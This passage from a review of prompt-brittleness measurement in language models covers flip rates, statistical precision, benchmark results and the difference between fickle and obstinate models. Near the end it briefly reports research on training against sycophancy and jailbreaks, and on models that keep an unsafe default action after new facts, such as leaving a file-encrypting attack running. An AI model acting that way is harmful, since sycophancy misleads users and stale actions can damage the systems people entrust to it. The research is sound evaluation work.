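However, this comparison changes more than the scoring. The usual rule for multiple-choice questions compares the options' log-probabilities right after the prompt, while the judge reads a generated reply. In one of the templates, the model is instructed to answer "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. The likely next token is therefore "I", and the probabilities of the option letters there are poor evidence of the model's choice. Under the usual rule, Gemma-2's accuracy fell as low as 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Much of the 0.28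 therefore probably comes from reading probabilities at the wrong position.

A judge isn't always needed. For the maths benchmark, the usual rule extracts the final answer and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the correct one. This rule gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge did.

In a study by Hua and colleagues, three annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompt templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The paper concludes that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct, but these labels don't support that conclusion for individual questions.

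| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy hardly moved between templates, yet its correctness changed on 14% of the questions. Gains and losses must have nearly cancelled.

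The 27% is an any-flip share over 12 templates, so two particular templates would disagree less often. Some of it may also be decoding noise or labelling error. The study also reports Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement between templates that doesn't grow with the number of templates. It was between 0.67 and 0.79 on the six benchmarks. When answers are either right or wrong, one minus this kappa equals the share of variance due to wording, so that share was 21% to 33%. Better scoring makes average accuracy much steadier, but a good deal of brittleness remains.

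Using a judge also adds a second language model, whose verdicts may depend on its own prompt. *JudgeSense* raises this objection to *Flaw or Artifact?*. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues kept the judge's prompt nearly the same throughout and tried GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge. Most results barely changed, but the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini did.

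### Is the scoring rule part of the classifier?

In a deployed system, the scoring rule is part of the classifier. If a company's software searches replies for the word "positive", and a paraphrase makes the model write "favourable" instead, the software gets no label. This failure matters to users as much as a change in the model's judgement would. Chen and colleagues found that malformed output caused 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures and under 1% of Gemini's. Those failures shouldn't be excused as scoring errors, because a program can't run a malformed function call.

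But a measure of the model's own brittleness should exclude the effects of a rule that nobody would use in practice. These effects can be large. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a keyword search put the rate of one kind of information leak at 39.3%, while a model judge put it at 4.4%. Relying on keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

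An evaluator testing a deployed system should use that system's own answer-extraction rule. For comparing models, a better choice is a rule that people have checked against a sample of replies under every template, since a rule that works for one template may fail for another. If two reasonable rules give different flip rates, the evaluator should report both, because the difference shows how much of the brittleness a better parser could remove.

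### How precise a flip rate is

Even with no decoding noise and perfect scoring, a flip rate would vary with the choice of items. Wang calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise, but reducing data noise requires more items.

For N independent items with one variant each, a flip rate f has a standard error of

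√[f(1 − f)/N].

The standard error of a 10% flip rate measured on 500 items is √(0.09/500), or 1.34 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is 10% ± 2.6 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many items. The formula fails when no items flip, because it gives a margin of zero. A true flip rate of 0.6% would produce no flips on 500 items about 5% of the time.

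Testing more variants of each item helps less than it seems to. Ten variants of 500 items give 5,000 pairs, but the variants of an item share its subject, its difficulty and often its small margin. If ρ is the correlation between flips on two variants of the same item, and each item has K variants, the standard error becomes

√{[f(1 − f)/N] · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K}.

| Correlation between variants | Margin for a 10% flip rate, 500 items with 10 variants each |
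|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.8 points |
| 0.3 | ±1.6 points |
| 1 | ±2.6 points |

Treating all 5,000 pairs as independent assumes the case in the first row. If the same items always flip, the extra variants add no precision. The evaluator can calculate the standard error without knowing ρ by finding the share of variants that flip for each item, then dividing the standard deviation of those shares by √N. A bootstrap also works if it resamples whole items with replacement and keeps each item's variants together.

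The clinical study's 8.7% floor for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from 4,320 comparisons across only 16 cases. Resampling whole cases gave an interval from 5.6% to 11.7%, whereas treating the comparisons as independent would give a margin of only about ±0.8 points. An earlier run with four cases put the floor at 13.6%.

The independent unit can be larger than an item. If several questions refer to one passage, the passage is the unit. A thousand items answered under two templates give a precise comparison of those two templates, but provide only one pair from which to generalise about rewording. Models may not be independent either. When *JudgeSense* grouped models by the company that trained them, two of its four claims no longer held.

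### Comparing two models

Two models should answer the same items in the same variants so that the evaluator can compare them item by item. Suppose model A flips on 50 of 500 items (10%) and model B on 35 (7%). If they had answered separate sets of items, the difference in flip rates would be 3.0 ± 3.5 points, which is compatible with no difference.

Now suppose they answered the same items and both flipped on 25 of them. Those 25 don't help to tell the models apart, and neither do the items on which both were stable. Only A flipped on another 25 items, and only B on 10. If a is the share of items on which only A flips, and b the share on which only B does, the standard error of the difference is

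√{[a + b − (a − b)²]/N}.

Here a is 0.05 and b is 0.02, so the difference is 3.0 ± 2.3 points, an interval that excludes zero. An exact sign test, also known as McNemar's test, gives a probability of about 1.7% that 35 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 10. With several variants per item, the evaluator can take the difference between the two models' flip shares on each item and divide the standard deviation of those differences by √N to get the standard error.

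The gain from pairing depends on how often the models flip on the same items. If their flips were unrelated, only three or four items would flip for both, and the paired margin would be about as wide as the unpaired one. Wang found that models of similar accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference in accuracy had to be at least about 11 points to count as significant without pairing, and about 8 with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each question reduced this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Those figures are for accuracy, and the gain for flip rates could be smaller or larger.

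## How brittle recent models are under these measures

Most models tested for brittleness in 2026 came out in 2025 or earlier. The newest with detailed results are GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. No published study appears to have measured how rewording affects GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so the figures in this section shouldn't be extended to them. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but it tests whether models give in to misleading pressure over several turns. That is a different weakness from sensitivity to rewording, because a misleading argument adds new content to the input.

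### Accuracy under four kinds of edit

The broadest test is the October 2026 version of Brittlebench. Romanou and colleagues ran two commercial and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. They sorted their edits, which they had checked for damage to the correct answer, into four families:

- Word-level edits add typos or stray spaces, delete function words, and split or merge words.
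- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing replaces the question with a rewording by GPT-4o.

The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most damaging edit in each family, averaged over the benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

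| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

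Word-level edits lowered every model's accuracy by a similar amount, which is unsurprising given how heavy the default typo setting is. The loss from padding varied much more between models and depended on the exact characters used. Qwen3-8B lost 16.5 points when quotation marks surrounded the prompt but none when spaces did. Edits can also compound. On MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 45%, and the loss depended on which edit came first.

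Some of the largest losses probably come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The models had to put their choice inside a tag, and the program checked only there. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, although guessing would give between 20% and 25% on most of these benchmarks. A model scoring that far below chance is probably omitting or misusing the tag, so the low score is weak evidence that the model's choices changed.

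GPT-5's results also need care. Every edit outside the padding family lowered its score by at least 3.6 points. Spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, but lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1. Such similar losses from different edits suggest a shared cause, perhaps a difference in how those runs were set up. GPT-5 also scored lower without edits (74.0%) than the much smaller Qwen3-4B (75.7%), so minimal thinking may have lowered its scores throughout. The 95% interval for its paraphrasing loss, which reflects the choice of benchmarks, is 0.7 to 12.4 points.

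*Hallucination-R1* (2026) provides separate evidence that paraphrases change GPT-5's answers, using a paraphrase generator built to probe robustness. Among TruthfulQA questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer for 4.5% to 6.2%. With five paraphrases, at least one led to a wrong answer for 11.9% to 14.6% of those questions.

### Rankings and shares of variance

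In Brittlebench, a single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours. Such a swap still leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the old and new rankings. In prompts without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for edits to spaces around punctuation and between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, so most of those changes were small. Edits to quotation marks and line breaks rearranged the models much more, with average correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. Each prompt ran only once, so some of the small changes may be noise.

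Wording accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. As Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, harsher edits would raise these shares, so they can be compared only between models tested on the same set of edits.

Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, but difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks. The researchers suggest that models have become similarly competent on MMLU and GPQA, which leaves wording as the main source of difference between them. For GPQA, guessing is at least as likely an explanation. Its questions are hard enough that these models must often guess. If a model guesses afresh for each wording, it finds no items consistently easier than others, so wording accounts for all of its variance.

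### Changing words and changing sentences

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested changes in vocabulary and sentence structure separately on 23 models, with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. For the lexical version, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a parser found sentences that allowed a change such as from active to passive voice, and Llama made the change.

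On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. The gap between the two effects was smaller on the two tasks that are not classification. On SQuAD, where the model copies an answer out of a passage, the losses were 3.4 and 2.7 points of F1. On AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions marked out of 50, they were 1.3 and 0.5 points. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract grammar.

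Brittlebench doesn't show this pattern. Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.8 points there under lexical paraphrasing and 0.9 under syntactic paraphrasing, compared with 9.3 and 1.6 on MMLU in the other study. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.7 points under lexical paraphrasing in Brittlebench but lost 8.1 from synonyms on MMLU. *PSF-Med* found the reverse, with structural changes altering more answers than synonyms did.

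The most likely reason is that Kostić and colleagues also reworded the answer options. In their example, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow changes from the name of a theory, "Hierarchy of needs", to a paraphrase, "Ladder of necessities". The other options change too, such as "Goal-setting", which becomes "Objective-establishing". A model can lose accuracy because the rewording removed a technical term it had learned, and a person who had studied psychology might hesitate as well. The paper describes no human check of the reworded questions. Its syntactic versions keep such terms, so the gap between 7.7 and 1.6 points probably overstates how much more vocabulary matters than grammar.

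The two studies' findings on rankings also seem to conflict. Kostić and colleagues call the MMLU ranking highly stable, with a Kendall correlation of 0.98 between the rankings before and after synonym substitution. In their published scores, only two of the 253 pairs of models clearly swapped places: GPT-4.1-mini overtook GPT-OSS-20B, and Gemma-3-4B overtook Llama-3.2-3B. Under Brittlebench's rule, these swaps would count as a changed ranking.

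### Flip rates on medical questions

Both of those studies report net losses of accuracy rather than the number of flips. *perturber* (2026), a tool for generating such edits, swapped easily confused words in ARC questions. This changed about fifty answers from each model tested but barely changed any model's accuracy.

The clinical study by Alkaeed and colleagues measures flips directly, using the rewordings that passed its two-way entailment test and later reviews. It tests 16 open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them adapted to medicine, on about 100 questions from each of two datasets, DiagnosisQA and the harder MedQA. The researchers took each answer from the probabilities of the five option letters, so random sampling and unreadable replies could not affect the results.

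In the clinical study, between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed a model's answer, on average. Llama-3.1-8B changed 7% of its answers on DiagnosisQA and 12% on MedQA. Its net loss under paraphrasing in Brittlebench was zero, but the two results are not directly comparable because the questions differ and the clinical study ran compressed copies of the models.

The study also reports the share of questions on which at least one wording changed whether the answer was correct. These are three results on MedQA:

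| Model | Accuracy on original wording | Rewordings that changed the answer | Questions whose correctness changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29% | 11% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B Biomedical | 72% | 15% | 37% |

The smallest model changed its answer almost as often as Llama did. It looks by far the steadiest when judged by correctness, probably because many of its changes were from one wrong option to another.

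Rephrasing the question itself and replacing clinical terms with everyday language were among the most disruptive changes. Expanding abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice had less effect. Medical training had no consistent effect, and most differences between medical models and their general counterparts were not statistically significant.

The average change in the top option's probability was between 0.04 and 0.09 and was only weakly related to how often a model flipped. This is expected, because flips also depend on the margin. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.90 on MedQA but was right 40% of the time.

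Compression affected some of these results. The main experiment stored weights in 4 bits, and the researchers repeated it at 16 bits for eight models. They describe the effect as small, which was true for most models, but Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate on DiagnosisQA was 3% at 16 bits and 7% at 4 bits, and MedLLaMA3-8B's on MedQA was 10% at 16 bits and 16% at 4 bits. A flip rate measured on a compressed model may therefore be too high for the original.

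### Changes inside the model

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for instability that doesn't change the model's answer. They hide different combinations of words in a question and record the log-odds of the correct answer each time. An interaction is the part of the log-odds that appears only when all the words in a particular set are present.

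Suppose the log-odds are 0 with both words of "green hand" hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible, and 1.0 with both visible. The interaction between the two words is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.7, which reflects the idiom's meaning of "beginner". Adding all the interactions, including the single-word effects, to the starting value gives the model's log-odds exactly.

The researchers then change the template, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and compare the interactions. If an interaction has the scaled strength a under one template and b under the other, its change is

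|a − b| / [(|a| + |b|)/2].

This is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the sign reverses. The final score averages it over all interactions that are strong under at least one template, over pairs of templates and over questions.

Among 50 open-weight models, scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. These scores are very high for changes of letter case and separators. An interaction that keeps its sign has to grow or shrink by a factor of about 4.5 to reach 1.27. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of strong interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

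Models with higher interaction scores tended to have lower output consistency, a simpler measure that gives the share of questions that get the same answer under different templates. But the interaction score does not directly measure brittleness in the sense of changed predictions. Large changes in interactions can cancel out and leave the probabilities the same. The score also relies on questions with words hidden, which users don't normally send.

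Qin and colleagues also found that interactions among many words were the least stable, and they take this to mean that models represent complex patterns unreliably. Part of the instability may come from arithmetic, because an interaction among k words combines 2ᵏ outputs with alternating signs. If each output moved by a small independent amount, the typical error in the interaction would be √(2ᵏ) times that amount, or 2 times for two words and 16 times for eight.

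### Are larger models steadier?

Qin and colleagues report that larger models within a series had lower interaction scores. Kostić and colleagues report almost the opposite for MMLU, where larger models tended to lose more from synonyms (the correlation between this loss and the log of model size was 0.84). On their other two tasks, larger models tended to lose less.

The MMLU result depends on counting the loss in points. A small model that is barely better than guessing has few points to lose. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a fairer comparison divides each loss by the model's original accuracy above that level:

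| Model | Original accuracy | Loss from synonyms (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
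| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

By this measure, the largest Llama and Qwen models are somewhat steadier than the smallest, and size makes little difference for Gemma.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It tests eight open-weight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, averaging about 20 rewordings per problem. It concludes that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lose far more correct answers under rewording than they gain.

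Let A be a model's original accuracy, a the share of its correct answers that at least one rewording breaks, and b the share of its wrong answers that at least one rewording repairs. Losses minus gains are then

aA − b(1 − A) = (a + b)A − b.

This rises with A even if a and b are the same for every model, because a strong model has more correct answers to lose. The paper's figures show that strong models lost a smaller share of their correct answers. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, 60% of GPT-OSS-20B's correct answers became wrong under at least one rewording, compared with 94% of Mistral-7B's.

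These figures are worst cases over many rewordings. If 20 independent rewordings each broke 4.5% of answers, together they would produce the 60%. The figures also depend on the models that wrote, checked and scored the rewordings. Replacing those models lowered the average share of problems lost from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. Nobody compared the models' checks with human judgement.

In Brittlebench, size helped with some edits and not others. The larger Llama-3.1 model lost about half as much from padding as the smaller one, but Qwen3-4B lost less than Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy on misspelled French, but their probabilities weren't always more stable. Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy under heavy keyboard typos than under light ones, although the heavy typos made the correct answers less probable.

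Findings on worked examples in the prompt also conflict. Qin and colleagues found that a single example greatly reduced the interaction score. In Brittlebench, examples made rankings steadier but increased some losses. Typos lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 7.5 points without examples and 18.3 with them, and Qwen3-8B's loss from quotation marks rose from 16.5 to 27.3 points when examples were added. Examples may help a model ignore the letter case of a template without helping it read a damaged question or produce a readable answer.

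### Does reasoning help?

Romanou and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 was less brittle to typos, deleted function words and extra spaces when it wrote out its reasoning. These edits lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning thus reduced the drop from 2.79 to 2.38 points, a statistically significant but small improvement.

Both drops are much smaller than Claude's average drop of 5.1 points from the same three edits in the main experiment. The reasoning experiment left out questions where the program couldn't extract an answer, and it seems to have pooled all questions instead of weighting the benchmarks equally. Either difference could have reduced the measured effect.

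The researchers suggest that reasoning helps only when the edits don't damage the reasoning. GPT-5 rated the written reasoning about two points lower on a 100-point scale when the prompt contained an edit, and higher ratings were associated with correct answers. But GPT-5 was given the correct answer along with the reasoning. Although it was instructed to ignore whether the model was right, it could still have given lower ratings to reasoning that led to a different answer, which would also explain the association.

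Results on an older model also suggest that written reasoning has a limited benefit. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 problems from each of four datasets. Written reasoning raised its accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but typos that swapped letters lowered it to 70%. On the other three datasets, reasoning gave no consistent advantage. The models in *The Wording Effect* all reasoned step by step, and rewording still changed many of their answers.

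## What a low brittleness score does not show

A classifier that gives every input the same probabilities is useless, but its flip rate, prediction shift and within-item variance are all zero whatever changes the tester makes. Training can produce a classifier close to this. The RoBERTa model that Srikanth and colleagues trained on few examples gave every problem the same label.

A stable but useless classifier can be harder to spot. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews using only the film's title. It gives different labels to different reviews, but paraphrasing a review never changes its label as long as the title stays the same.

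### Stable but wrong

A prediction can be stable or unstable, and it can be right or wrong. For the film review, whose correct label is positive, the four combinations look like this:

| | Right on the original | Wrong on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | positive → positive | neutral → neutral |
| Unstable | positive → neutral | neutral → positive, or neutral → negative |

A low brittleness score does not show that a classifier is accurate. Suppose a two-label classifier is right on 95% of inputs. If we swap its two labels everywhere, along with their probabilities, it is right on only 5%. Its flip rate, total variation, KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence do not change, because they compare the model's predictions only with each other. The within-item variance uses the answer key, but it does not change either, because each item's share of correct wordings goes from θ to 1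 − θ, which leaves θ(1 − θ) the same.

A high flip rate limits accuracy because at least one answer in every flip is wrong, but a model with a flip rate of zero can have any accuracy. If it gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, a majority vote over the paraphrases will also be wrong.

### Failing to change the answer

The opposite fault is to keep an answer when the correct label changes:

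ℓ(T(x)) ≠ ℓ(x), but ŷ(T(x)) = ŷ(x).

Brittleness tests include only changes that preserve the correct label, so they can't detect when a sentiment classifier ignores an added "not" and keeps its answer even though the sentiment has reversed. To ensure that the mistake is on the altered input, researchers usually require the classifier's answer to the original input to be correct.

The fault first drew attention in image recognition. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that they could run backwards. Its last layer held 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that it didn't use for the decision. They combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. This produced an image that looked like the second but received exactly the same 1,000 probabilities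 as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as some standard networks of the time, and a similar attack also worked on an ordinary network. The researchers blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label but not for using all the relevant ones.

### Can training for stability make this worse?

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training a model to ignore small changes can make it ignore changes that matter. Suppose a model is trained to ignore every change to an input x up to size ε. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label of x. If ε is larger than ε*, the model learns to ignore a change that matters, and if ε is smaller, the model may still react to larger changes that don't matter. No choice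 of ε avoids both faults unless every change that preserves the correct label is smaller than every change that alters it. Text clearly fails this condition, since replacing "good" with "bad" changes one word and a faithful paraphrase may change ten. They also prove that finding a measure of size that meets the condition is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

They tested this on handwritten digits. They altered images without changing any pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept those that people now read as a different digit. An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of these images, while five networks designed to resist small changes agreed on 8% to 27%. Another network had been proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within that limit. It agreed with people on 12% of 50 digits that one researcher redrew by hand within the same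 limit. People saw a new digit in 88% of those 50, so a network that never changed its answer would score about 12%.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in text. They call a model fickle if it changes its answer when it shouldn't, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when it shouldn't. One attack replaced words with synonyms to change a correct answer. The other replaced one word with its antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. The table gives the success rates on MultiNLI for two models under four kinds of training:

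| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Attack examples (A2T) | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER greatly reduced fickleness but increased obstinacy. A2T reduced fickleness less and barely affected obstinacy. Balanced training reduced both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. This method pulls a text's internal representation towards that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. But its training used the same kind of antonym swap as the test, so it may help less with other changes of meaning.

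Invalid variants may explain part of SAFER's result. SAFER takes its synonyms from words with similar embeddings, which can include antonyms, so some of the training may have taught the models to ignore a reversal of meaning. The antonym rates are also too high in absolute terms, because an antonym doesn't always change the correct label.

Developers now train language models for consistency as well. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) writes the general objective as

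E [d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))],

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two alterations or sampling methods, and f is the model's output or internal state. This is essentially average brittleness used as a training loss. It contains no correct labels, so a constant classifier minimises it.

Practical methods therefore have to keep the model's answers useful. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use the model's own responses as training targets. Their training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues in the prompt, such as leading questions. They argue that fresh responses from the model avoid the loss of capability that outdated training data can cause. Their work is evidence against a general trade-off between consistency and capability, but the model's own responses include its mistakes, and this method does not train the model to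 correct them.

### Contrast sets

A tester needs edits that change the correct label to detect obstinacy. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to test items, usually ones that alter the correct answer, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model's contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every item right.

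A constant classifier can't do well on this test. It gets 50% accuracy and zero consistency if every set contains one positive and one negative review. A classifier with its labels swapped also fails, because the test measures whether answers are correct, not just whether they change.

The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it passed 77.8% of the sets. On yes/no reading questions, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and it passed 59.0% of the sets. People did about as well on the edited reviews (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%). These models are old, so the method matters more than the scores.

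Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model misplaces the boundary between labels near that item, but a pass doesn't show that the boundary is right, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits. A low brittleness score has the same limitation, since the test covers only the variants someone generated.

Newer models can be obstinate too. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 programming problems and repeatedly swapped a word that defines the task, such as "max" for "min". They then ran the models' code on the tests for the original problem and counted a program as adapting to the edit if it failed them. Only 54% of the programs failed. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

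The 54% is a rough measure. Between 8% and 15% of the programs failed even without an edit, and failing the old tests doesn't prove that a program solves the new problem. The original function name also stayed in the prompt, where it could contradict the edited text. When a neutral name replaced it, the share of programs that changed rose to about two thirds.

### FLUKE

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, test both demands together. They count a model as robust if its prediction stays the same when the label does, and changes with the label when the label changes. Let oᵢ be 1 if the model is right on original item i and 0 if not, and let mᵢ be the same for the modified item. Their score is

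U = (100/N) Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|,

so a lower score is better.

GPT-4o edited the items in up to 17 ways, from spelling mistakes to negation and Singaporean English, producing about 100 modified items per edit and task. People checked the edits and decided whether the correct label had changed. For example, negation can change the answer to a maths problem. In one problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a sports team, and the task is to find how many students are not on it. The answer is 17. If those fractions are instead *not* on the team, the answer is 7.

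The tests covered three small models trained for the classification tasks, three general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and two reasoning models (GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1). The small models took only the first four tasks in this table of average scores:

| Task | All models, all edits | All models, negation | General models, all edits | GPT-5, all edits | DeepSeek R1, all edits |
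|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5.6 | 19.1 | 4.2 to 8.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Contradictions in dialogue | 7.8 | 30.0 | 5.1 to 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 11.1 | 24.4 | 9.7 to 12.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Finding names | 8.4 | 7.4 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| School maths | 2.9 | 12.8 | 2.7 to 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Following instructions | 10.5 | 23.2 | 8.3 to 12.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |

Models handled negation far worse than the average edit on every task except finding names, where negation rarely matters. Larger models did only slightly better. On the maths problems, the negation score was 22 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 18 with 405 billion.

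The reasoning models did better on maths but worse at finding names. But they ran at a temperature of 1 and the general models at 0, so random variation raised only the reasoning models' brittleness scores. When finding names, DeepSeek scored between 8 and 15 on every edit, including harmless ones, except changes of place and culture. A constant level of random variation would produce a similar pattern.

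An item also scores 0 if the model gets it wrong both before and after an edit. And because most of the edits preserve the label, a classifier that always gives the same answer does well on average. Negation changed 53% of the sentiment labels, and the paper lists no label changes for the other 16 edits on that task. Such a classifier would therefore score 53 on negation and 0 on the rest. Its average would be about 3.1, which is lower than the scores of all eight models, including GPT-5 at 3.6.

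Reporting two rates separately would avoid this problem. The first is how often the prediction changes when the correct label doesn't, and the second is how often the prediction stays the same when the correct label changes. A classifier that always predicts the same label scores a perfect 0% on the first and the worst possible 100% on the second. Accuracy still needs to be reported, because a two-label classifier that is always wrong scores 0% on both.

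Some edits leave an input with no correct answer, so any label is wrong, whether or not it changed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) argues that a reliable model should refuse or point out the problem in such cases.

### Another meaning of "brittle"

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, use "brittle" for the opposite fault. They call a model's safety brittle if the model picks the best action in the usual context but fails to switch after new information makes a different action best. For instance, leaving a process alone may normally be safe, but not if the process is encrypting a company's files in an attack.

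Among cases where a model first chose the expected action, the Brittle Safety Rate is the share in which it keeps that action after an update changes the label. A flip rate instead counts changes of action, so a model that always picks the same action has a flip rate of zero and a Brittle Safety Rate of 100%. This use of "brittle" is in one way closer to McCarthy's, since MYCIN also kept to its usual advice in a case where that advice was fatal.

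Across 12 models, the Brittle Safety Rate averaged 32.4% on safety dilemmas and 15.1% on everyday commonsense questions. Accuracy without the update predicted this rate poorly. On dilemmas about limited resources, Qwen3-32B chose the expected action 93.6% of the time without the update and had a Brittle Safety Rate of 13.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B chose it 96.0% of the time and had a rate of 90.0%.

Keeping the original action isn't always a mistake. Human reviewers found 94.3% of a sample of the updates valid, so a few may not have changed the best action. Some models also rejected the update as possible manipulation. That can be sensible, since Irpan and colleagues describe training that teaches a model to ignore misleading text in a prompt. Whether a model should ignore an added sentence depends on what the sentence says and whether the model has reason to trust it.

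### Calibration and new kinds of data

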